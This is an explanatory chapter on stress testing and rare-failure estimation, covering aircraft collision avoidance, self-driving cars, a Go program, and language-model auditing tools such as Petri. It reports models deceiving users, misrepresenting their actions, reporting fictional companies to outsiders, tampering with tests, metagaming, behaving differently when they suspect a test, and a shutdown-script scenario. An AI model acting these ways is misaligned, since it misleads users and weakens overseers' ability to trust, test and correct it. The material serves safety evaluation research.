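Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system called TCAS. The tests counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

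The tree search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction from the system. The simulated pilots always obeyed, but took five seconds to react to the first instruction and three seconds for later ones. The researchers drew 100 starting situations with two aircraft from a statistical model of radar data and ran 2,000 search iterations for each. The search found a near-collision in 18 of them, while random sampling with the same computing time found none. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 situations.

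In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the system told one pilot to climb but before that pilot reacted. By the time the pilot began to climb, the other aircraft was above. A tester who checked the instructions without simulating the delay would have missed these failures.

The search also found a weakness in the way ACAS X coordinates three aircraft. The system handles them in pairs, so one aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally that aircraft stays level while the others climb or descend. In these runs, all three received conflicting messages and followed the same instruction without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about the problem, which is good evidence that the search can find real faults as well as oddities of the simulator.

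Finding a failure didn't always mean the developers should prevent it. In some runs, a pilot suddenly flew towards another aircraft just as the two were about to pass. ACAS X could guard against this by intervening earlier, but it would raise more unnecessary alarms in ordinary flights.

### Failures in one system but not the other

A developer who replaces one version with another may care most about new failures. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one with the new system and one with the old, and gives both the same seeds. The reward is

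reward for the new system's result − reward for the old system's result + the log-likelihoods of both runs.

The search gets the highest reward when the new system fails and the old one stays safe. Both copies of the simulation produce the same disturbances until the two systems act differently. After that, the same seeds can produce different disturbances because the situations differ.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for cases in which a later ACAS X prototype had a near-collision and TCAS didn't, and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained such a failure. When they searched for the opposite case, they found 39 paths on which only TCAS failed.

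Paths from the same starting situation can be nearly identical, so it is better to count starting situations than paths. The ACAS X failures came from 10 starting situations and the TCAS failures from 22, a difference of about two standard errors. ACAS X also had 17 to 54 per cent fewer near-collisions than TCAS in much larger random simulations. Those simulations are better evidence of which system is safer overall, but the search shows where the safer system is weaker. For example, ACAS X tends to give its instructions later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alarms but sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

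The shop could use the same approach to compare its old and new refund agents. It would give both agents the same parcels and simulated customers, then search for cases in which only the new agent pays a refund twice. A simulated customer would soon write different messages to each agent, so the comparison would be closest in the first few steps.

### Tree search against reinforcement learning

A neural network can also learn which disturbances to choose. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared this approach with tree search in a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The driving program was deliberately simple and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

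Both methods found collisions in all three scenarios, and the neural network found more likely ones. Koren and colleagues also write that the network needed less than 1 per cent as many simulator steps as tree search, but their figures don't support this in every scenario. They multiplied the average for a single tree search by 100 to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result. The table shows the average both with and without this multiplication.

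| Scenario | Tree search, published figure | Tree search, single run | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting nearer | 491 million | 4.9 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, starting further away | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 16.1 million | 1 million |

In the second scenario, the network used 43 per cent as many steps as the published figure for tree search, but a single tree search found a collision in far fewer steps than the network used. Even the single-run comparison isn't quite fair, because the tree-search figures count the steps needed to find a collision, while the network's count the steps it took to settle on a solution. The network probably has a real advantage in harder problems, but the size of that advantage is unclear.

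Koren and colleagues also found that they had defined the failure event too broadly. In the first and third scenarios, the pedestrian walked into the car, so those collisions didn't show how to improve the car. The car was at fault only in the second scenario, because it didn't check for people approaching the crossing. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, though this requires a formal definition of responsibility.

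In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) later compared the methods from 32 starting points. Tree search found a collision from 21 of them, while two kinds of neural network, trained separately for each starting point, found collisions from 29 and 30. The collisions that tree search found were more likely on average, but the methods succeeded from different starting points, so the averages are hard to compare.

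A single network trained on the whole range of starting situations found collisions from only 25 of the 32 points, but when it could start anywhere in the region around each point, it found one in all 32 regions. The most likely collision didn't start at any of the 32 points, so a search from only those points would have missed it.

### A hidden weakness in a Go program

A system that performs well on average can still have a failure that a search finds reliably. KataGo is a freely available program that plays the board game Go better than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which first appeared in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to beat it. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

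An adversarial program beat KataGo without playing Go well. It led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, then captured the ring. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer. Ordinary opponents rarely create such a position, so KataGo's results against them didn't reveal the problem.

KataGo chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, and searching further ahead helped it only partly. With about ten million search steps per move, the attacking program still won about 72 per cent of the games against it. KataGo's evaluation of the positions was wrong, and a deeper search that relies on the same evaluation can repeat the mistake.

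Retraining didn't remove the weakness either. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences, including repeated training against new attackers. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. A developer who fixes a failure therefore needs to search for new attacks, because replaying the old one only tests whether that attack still works.

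### Automated auditors for language models

In a conversation, the possible disturbances include anything a user might write, and no formula gives the likelihood of each message. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that leaves the search to another language model. Petri has three parts:

- The auditor plays the users and the tools, and tries to bring out a particular kind of behaviour.
- The target is the system under test.
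- The judge is a grader that reads the finished transcript and scores it on 36 scales, such as deception of users and self-preservation.

A researcher starts an audit with a seed instruction (unrelated to the random seeds in adaptive stress testing), which describes in plain language the scenario, the tools available and the behaviour to look for. The shop might ask the auditor to play a customer who ends up with two parcels, and to see whether the agent pays twice. Anthropic found that detailed instructions work best because current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so Petri depends on people to think of what might go wrong.

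The auditor can write messages, invent tools and their results, and write the target's standing instructions and the beginning of the target's reply. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and continue differently. For example, if the refund agent detects the connection when the customer mentions both parcels at once, the auditor can go back and have the customer mention only one.

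This resembles a tree search, but the auditor decides which branch to try without keeping counts or averages. Early versions of the auditor seldom used rollback and kept repeating requests that the target had refused. Some pushed the target so hard that its behaviour no longer reflected its own tendencies. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions to reduce both problems, but says the balance is still imperfect.

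Adaptive stress testing scores each disturbance by its likelihood. Petri's auditor does not measure how likely a real user is to write the messages it sends, so the failures it finds can range from everyday to far-fetched.

### Petri's first results and later versions

In October 2025, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each served as auditor and as judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had roughly the best results. Average scores for misaligned behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.15 for these two to 0.44 for the worst of the 13 models Anthropic charted. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users most.

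A model's score depends on how many of the seed instructions try to bring out the behaviour, so a score of 0.15 doesn't mean that the model misbehaves in 15 per cent of conversations. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. All 2,775 scores come from the same 111 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence for that comparison than 2,775 independent scores would be. The judges also had biases, and GPT-5, for example, rated several OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. When one judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically only 0.75 to 0.85.

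Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. Some cover new kinds of scenario, such as collusion between agents. The release also added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. In the new tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for acting without being asked and then misrepresenting what it had done.

Petri 3.0 separates the auditor from the target, so researchers can change one without the other. Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool for studying one chosen behaviour in more depth. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the instructions and surrounding software it would have in real use. However, Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the auditor still invents the results of most tool calls, so errors in simulated tools can still affect the outcome.

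Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they have been among the best performers. The company has now handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. Mitchell (2026) reported the transfer on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Independent control makes it harder for one developer to shape the tests in its own favour but doesn't remove the biases of the models that act as auditors and judges.

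### Existence and frequency

A search can show that a failure is possible in the simulator, but it doesn't measure how often users will encounter that failure. The ACAS X search found near-collisions in 18 per cent of its two-aircraft starting situations. A later version of ACAS X had near-collisions in about 0.017 per cent of about six million random encounters from the same statistical model. The search's rate is about a thousand times as high because the search controlled how the pilots flew.

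Lee and colleagues also give a probability density for each failure, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of the altitude crossings. The density helps to rank failures within the same model, but it is not the chance that the failure will happen.

The number of failures a search finds can be just as misleading. Moss and colleagues tested software that predicts an aircraft's route. In 5,000 runs, tree search found 4,394 failures and random sampling found only 5. But after tree search finds a failure, it keeps producing similar ones to find the most likely version, and many of these failures had the same cause, two identical waypoints in a row. Tree search found its first failure on run 61 and random sampling on run 128, so the advantage was much smaller for a developer who needs only one example of the fault.

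An auditor that can roll back a conversation also gets many chances to find a failure. If each branch has an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, an auditor that tries 50 branches has a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one. A model tested on 50 branches may therefore look worse than an equally safe model tested on only ten.

Estimating a failure rate from search results requires correcting for how the search chose its runs. Petri doesn't record the information needed for this, so the shop would have to measure the rate separately. Even without a rate, one double refund is enough reason to add the cap on refunds.

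### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A search tends to exploit simulator mistakes that make failures easier to reach, such as a simulated tool failing to record a refund. The aircraft study had milder problems of this kind. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it gives them an instruction, but the simulator left out the effect of these warnings. Lee and colleagues therefore think sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer in reality than in their model. In another near-collision, they couldn't tell whether the aircraft could have reached their starting positions in normal flight.

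Moss and colleagues also ran 5,000 routes drawn from a database of real flight procedures and found no failures. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate on such routes below 0.06 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The failures on simulated routes could still reveal a real programming error, but the developers had less reason to expect that error to cause failures in everyday use.

When a language model is tested in a fictional scenario, the story itself can cause the failure. Anthropic used Petri to place models inside fictional companies, where they found evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders, sometimes even when the documents stated that it was only dumping clean water into the sea. This suggests that the models were partly following the conventions of a story about a scandal. Anthropic also found that models were much less likely to report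 anything when their instructions didn't tell them to act independently. The result is therefore relevant to a developer who plans to give a model that much independence, but is weak evidence of how an ordinary assistant would behave.

The evaluator can check a failure by rerunning the test with the real payment software and with details of the setup changed. If the auditor helped produce the failure, for example by starting the target's reply, the evaluator should also try to reproduce it without that help.

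When a failure turns out to be an artefact, the evaluator should correct the simulator and run the search again. Most of the first search may have gone into the artefact, so it provides little evidence about whether the agent has other, real failures.

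## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A search makes failures common by controlling what customers or pilots do, so the share of its runs that fail doesn't measure how often the failure happens in normal use. But an evaluator who knows how much more likely the search made each run can correct for this. When failures are rare, this method can take far fewer runs than random sampling, and it can give an estimate where the rule of three would give only an upper limit.

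### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws runs from an altered distribution in which failures are common. Each run gets a weight, which is its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimated failure rate is

(1/*n*) × Σ *hᵢ* × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where *xᵢ* is the *i*th of *n* runs, *hᵢ* is 1 if the run contains the failure event and 0 if it doesn't, *p* is the original probability and *q* the altered one.

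Suppose a missing parcel turns up late in 1 in 100 of the shop's orders, 1 in 100 of those customers returns both parcels, and the agent then always pays twice. Double refunds therefore happen in 1 order in 10,000. The evaluator changes the simulator so that the late arrival and the return each have a probability of one half. In 1,000 runs, about 250 end in a double refund, each with a weight of (0.01 / 0.5)² = 0.0004. The estimate is 250 × 0.0004 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 5.5 per cent of its value. Random sampling would need about 3.3 million runs to be as precise.

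Suppose there is a second route to a double refund that the evaluator hasn't thought of. Impatient customers ask for the same refund by chat and by e-mail, and the agent pays both. This also happens in 1 order in 10,000, so the true rate of double refunds is 2 in 10,000. The altered simulator happens to make customers more patient, so the second route appears in only 1 run in 100,000. Each such run has a weight of 10.

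In 99 tests out of 100, none of the 1,000 runs takes the second route, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other test, a single run takes that route and adds 10/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 1 in 100, fifty times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over many such tests, but the shop will run only one.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. The variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true rate, is

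(1/*n*) × [ (1 − *r*)/*r* + χ²/*r* ].

Here *r* is the share of altered runs that fail, and χ² measures how unevenly the alteration has raised the probabilities of different failures. χ² is zero if every failure has become more likely by the same factor. With only the first route, *r* is 0.25, χ² is zero and the bracket equals 3. With both routes, the bracket is about 25,000, compared with about 5,000 for random sampling, so the altered simulator would need about five times as many runs.

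The evaluator usually can't see this problem in the results. In the 99 tests that miss the second route, every failure has the same small weight, so the estimate looks very stable.

### Training the traffic

To speed up such estimates for self-driving cars, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated background traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres at moments when these were likely to matter (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). They left uneventful moments out of the training data and weighted the results to estimate the accident rate in normal traffic. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, and they tried it with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles.

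The weights recover the failure rate under the traffic model, so they can't correct a traffic model in which other drivers cut in too often or too seldom. Researchers have since applied the same principle to language models. The driving study altered the traffic and left the car's software alone, but a language model picks its words by chance, so much of the randomness is in the system under test and the researchers alter the language model itself.

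### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how often checking one answer per request misses harmful ones. They put 313 harmful requests to five publicly available models, without trying to get round the models' refusals. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each answering 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 63.9 per cent.

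To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, they made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activations, drew answers from that version, and weighted each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe one. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is also a product, with one factor per token. If each of 50 tokens is 10 per cent more likely in the original model, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. For 500 tokens it would be about 5 × 10²⁰.

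Angell and colleagues had two ways to limit the weights. They could mix the two models' probabilities for each token. If the original model has a 10 per cent share, no token can contribute a factor above 10. They could also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that every later token contributes a factor of exactly 1, however long the answer is. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests and applied them to the rest.

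With 1,000 weighted answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The reported overall saving was 10 to 20 times. However, the comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary answers contained no failure, so it doesn't test the rarest cases. The estimates from ordinary answers are also rough. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per 10,000.

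This efficiency made it practical to study how much the wording of a request matters. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and without trying to attack the model being tested. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent in the worst of the 25 rewrites. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

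Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason first. They also give a formula for conversations, in which a conversation's weight is the product of the weights for each reply. These products can become very uneven for an agent that works through hundreds of steps.

### Training a less aligned copy

An adjusted model may still fail too rarely to be useful. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model, in small steps, to produce the failure more often. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original and gets stronger when the weights in the latest batch become too uneven.

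The training needs a signal that rises before the first failure appears. If the failure is that an agent obtains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. A signal that also rewards harmless deletions only wastes some runs. It is worse if the signal doesn't rise on some routes to the failure, because the copy may hardly ever take those routes, and the runs that do take them then get huge weights. The researchers warn that the observed weights can't prove that the copy covers every route.

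The researchers tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. The events were harmless stand-ins for failures, such as the model producing a particular word or text that a simple classifier rates as profane. For single words, they could calculate the true rate precisely by adding up the model's probability of the word at each step, even in texts where the word never appeared.

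For words that appear in between one in ten million and one in 100 million texts of 50 tokens, the method typically needed about 1,100 weighted samples to get 95 per cent of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth. Random sampling needed about 92 million. Including the cost of training, the saving in computing was about 950-fold. For commoner events, training costs more than it saves, as the results for three words in a fixed order show:

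| How often the event happens | Random samples needed | Weighted samples needed | Total computing, relative to random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 2.4 |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 0.03 |

Nobody has shown savings of this size for real safety failures, whose true rates are much harder to establish. Estimating a failure probability of one in a billion with a relative standard error of 10 per cent would take about 100 billion ordinary runs.

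### Splitting a rare event into levels

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of commoner events. The evaluator defines levels that lie on the way to the failure and multiplies the chances of getting from each to the next:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level).

Five levels with a chance of 0.1 each give 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

To estimate how often the double refund that requires five coincidences occurs, the shop starts 1,000 runs. The parcel is late in 110 of them. The shop discards the rest, copies the 110 until it has 1,000 runs with a late parcel, and continues those. The customer returns the replacement in 90 of them, and the shop copies these 90 in the same way. If the shares of runs that reach each successive coincidence are 0.11, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08, the estimate is their product, about 1 in 105,000.

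The shop has simulated 5,000 partial runs. If they were independent, the standard error would be about 21 per cent, and random sampling would need about 2.2 million runs to achieve the same error. The actual error is larger because copies of the same run share its early history.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to unfinished answers. They draw only from the original model, and periodically shift more of their samples to the beginnings that look most likely to end in the failure. They use the model's internal representations to identify these beginnings, so they don't need to train a second model. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with random sampling, on safety-related tasks with both small and large models.

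### Testing models through their public interface

Many outside evaluators can send a model prompts and read its answers but can't see its internal workings. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation, a form of splitting that needs only prompts and answers. The paper looks for answers that waste computing, either by running to at least 20,000 tokens or by repeating themselves almost completely.

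Their method turns 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens from a small language model's vocabulary. Changing the numbers slightly gives a similar prompt, so the researchers can start from a prompt that produced a long answer and try others near it. They accept or reject each change by a rule that preserves the original distribution among prompts whose answers are long enough.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 1,000 such prompts at its high reasoning setting, and the longest 10 per cent of answers had at least 878 tokens. Among new prompts whose answers were at least that long, the longest 10 per cent of answers had at least 1,719 tokens. Repeating the step from 1,719 tokens gave a threshold of 8,118. Of the answers in the final set, which all had at least 8,118 tokens, 33.5 per cent reached 20,000. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or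 about 3.4 in 10,000. The estimate used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would be expected to produce only about one such answer.

In four set-ups where the researchers also sampled at random, the average of five subset simulations fell within the 95 per cent interval of the random estimate. The researchers do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events. Ties can bias the result. If 300 of 1,000 answers are tied at the cut-off length, the true share at that level is 30 per cent, but the formula still counts it as 10 per cent.

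These rates don't predict how often real users will get such answers, because users don't normally send a model strings of tokens like these. The rate can also change greatly with the choice of vocabulary alone. Nemotron-Nano-9B produced overlong answers to 54.5 per cent of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but to only 0.93 per cent of those built from another model's. Evaluators can compare models using one fixed set of prompts, but to forecast a rate after release, they need prompts that resemble real use.

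### Extrapolating from the worst queries

An evaluator can also estimate a risk without producing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows a given behaviour. They then track how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

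They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

The worst of *n* queries should have a score that only about one query in *n* exceeds. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives

ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and converting back gives the forecast, *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

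Suppose that in 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. Their values of −ln *p* are about 9.2 and 13.8, so −ln *p* falls by a third when the number of queries rises tenfold. If this continues, it will be about 6.1 for 10,000 queries and 4.1 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then bring out the behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time. (This uses two points for simplicity, whereas the real fit uses ten.)

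Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual figure 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

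The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even errors this large made little practical difference, but a developer can't know in advance which forecasts will be badly wrong.

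Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers repeatedly sampled answers and checked them for a key word. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

Small risks add up across many queries, so the total risk matters as well as the risk from the worst query. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

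The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Attackers who learn from their failures break this assumption, as do users who find new uses for a model. The method can also miss a separate cause of failure. If one query in 50,000 contains an unusual file format that always makes the agent fail, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, so the ten highest scores will not reflect this failure.

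### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they require and in how they can mislead an evaluator:

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | How it can fail unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The probability of each run under the original and altered versions | The altered version covers every important route to failure | It misses a route, and the remaining weights look stable |
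| Splitting | Prompts and answers, or the ability to save and continue runs | A score rises on the way to failure | It discards a route that scores low until the last step |
| Extrapolation | The failure probability of each tested query | The trend among the worst queries continues | A rare kind of query fails for a different reason |

Methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs tend to err in different directions. An early paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), estimated how often small models would choose a particular next token when given random inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling over inputs often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens, because none of the sampled inputs produced them. Another early method, which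 recombines parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent, tended to overestimate the probabilities.

Which error is worse depends on the use. An estimate that is too low can let a dangerous model through, while one that is too high wastes the time of the people who investigate it. One standard penalty for an estimate *p* when the true rate is *q* is

*q*/*p* − ln(*q*/*p*) − 1.

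An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so Parulekar and Liu propose a version of the penalty that stays finite. They also introduce a splitting method that works on activations. When underestimates and overestimates counted roughly the same, this method did better than the recombining method on two of three small models and about as well on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombining method could score better because its estimates were too high.

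An evaluator can check any of these methods on a failure common enough to count directly. It is encouraging if the method's estimate matches the direct count, but the method could still miss some of the ways a much rarer failure can occur.

### Failures that no method counts

Every method here relies on the grader. If the shop's grader checks only refunds in money, and the agent also gives the customer store credit, *hᵢ* is zero for every such run. Weighting leaves that zero unchanged, and splitting and extrapolation miss these failures too.

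False flags can distort an importance-sampling estimate more than an ordinary one. In the first importance-sampling example, a run without a late parcel has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or about 2. If the grader wrongly flags one such run in a sample of 1,000, the error adds about 0.002 to the estimate, which is twenty times the true rate. People should therefore read the flagged runs with the largest weights first.

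The starting situations also limit what the shop can estimate. If the simulator has no gift cards, the shop can't estimate how often the agent will refund a gift card twice, however many simulations it runs. It has to discover such failures another way, such as an open-ended audit of real conversations, and add them to the simulator and the grader's instructions before it can estimate their rate.

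## When the system can tell it is being tested

A failure rate from a simulator helps the shop only if the refund agent treats simulated customers as it would real ones. Suppose the agent reads that a parcel arrived late, that the customer got a free replacement, and that the customer now wants to return both. The agent writes in its reasoning that the story looks like a trap, compares the two orders with unusual care, and refuses the second refund. If a real customer mentioned the same facts over three weeks, the agent might suspect nothing and pay both refunds.

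Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) draws a parallel with psychology, where people who know they are in a study may change their behaviour. It also describes an early case from 2024, in which Claude 3 Opus was looking for information in a text and remarked, unprompted, that an out-of-place statement was probably a test.

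### Spotting a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may be able to identify a test when asked but not do so unprompted. It may identify a likely test without writing so, or write that it is probably being tested without changing its behaviour. Identifying a test makes the result wrong only if it changes the model's behaviour, but it is easier to measure whether a model can identify tests and how often it mentions them.

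Suppose the agent takes a share *a* of test runs for tests, and a share *b* of real conversations. It misbehaves at a rate *p* when it suspects nothing and at a rate *q* when it suspects a test. If the situations are otherwise alike,

real rate − test rate = (*a* − *b*) × (*p* − *q*).

An agent might suspect a test in 99 per cent of test runs and 5 per cent of real conversations. If it pays twice in 2 per cent of cases when unsuspecting and never when suspicious, it will pay twice in 0.02 per cent of test runs and 1.9 per cent of real conversations, a rate 95 times as high. If suspicion makes the agent behave worse, the test will exaggerate the problem instead. The error disappears if suspicion doesn't affect behaviour, or if the agent suspects a test just as often in real conversations.

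### GPT-5.2 in tests, simulations and real use

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's transcripts from real ChatGPT use, from deployment simulation and from traditional tests, which included coding tasks, competition mathematics and tests for scheming. They took three measurements. A separate call to GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and classified it as real use or a test. One monitor looked for reasoning in which the model stated that it was in an alignment test. A second monitor looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how others will check or score the model's behaviour. The table compares real use with traditional alignment tests.

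| Share of GPT-5.2 transcripts | Alignment tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector was equally good at recognising the tests of ability. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It mistook real use for a test mostly when people were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Because the detector had to choose between "test" and "real use", its success shows what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, but not how often the model suspected a test while it was working.

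In the alignment tests, the model wrote about how others would judge it far more often than it wrote that it was in a test (last two rows), so a search for the word "test" would miss much of what it wrote about being judged. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that metagaming makes behaviour harder to interpret, and that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

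In the simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which means the detector classified at most about 14 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests. This is a considerable advantage of replaying real conversations, although GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations here. A candidate model might not have written the earlier replies in the prefix, and that mismatch could reveal the simulation. Replayed chats also contain few of the situations that worry evaluators most, such as an agent with a chance to sabotage its developer's research. Somebody still has to invent scenarios for those.

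### Why comparing works better than rating

Testers can measure the realism of an invented scenario by asking a judge to rate the transcript from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found these ratings hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated genuine coding sessions as tests, so a low score doesn't prove that a transcript looks artificial. The ratings also clustered around a few values, which hides small improvements.

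They preferred the realism win rate, which OpenAI also used for its tool simulator. Given pairs of one test transcript and one real one, it is the share in which a judge mistakes the test transcript for the real one. Because the judge must choose between the two, the measure doesn't depend on its general tendency to label transcripts as tests.

The result depends on which real transcripts are used in the comparison. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to classify conversations with harmful requests as tests and ordinary coding sessions as real use. A perfect copy of a dangerous situation could therefore score well below 50 per cent against ordinary sessions. The study's two comparison sets were also small. One had 25 coding sessions by one of the researchers, and the other had 30 mixed transcripts.

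The researchers considered giving the judge one test transcript among many real ones, but the judge could then just pick the odd one out. In one trial, the judge's explanation cited the test transcript's much greater length, which is unrelated to realism.

### Real instructions, tools and code

Petri's auditor normally invents the instructions, tools and code around the system under test. Kissane and colleagues instead gave it a library of real examples to copy or adapt. They tried this approach on reward hacking, here meaning making a failing software test pass by tampering with the test instead of fixing the program. In each of five scenarios, the user asked Sonnet 4.5 to fix a real bug without changing the tests. One of the tests was impossible for any correct program to pass.

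Across 50 audits in each condition, the average win rate rose from 4.6 per cent with standard Petri to 32.8 per cent with the library. The judge flagged transcripts as "too clean" much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to track.

The greater realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tampered slightly more, but the uncertainty was large. This is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic audits. But the judge could still recognise the improved audits about two-thirds of the time, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

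Real materials helped much less in a scenario where an agent learns that a new version is about to replace it and can edit the script that will shut it down. Even with the library, the win rate against the mixed transcripts was near zero. When the researchers rewrote the scenario in more detail, around a long and plausible research task, the rate rose to 15.0 per cent. Adding the library to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3 per cent, so the story was a bigger giveaway than the materials. In chat, too, example messages from real users did little to make the auditor's own messages more convincing.

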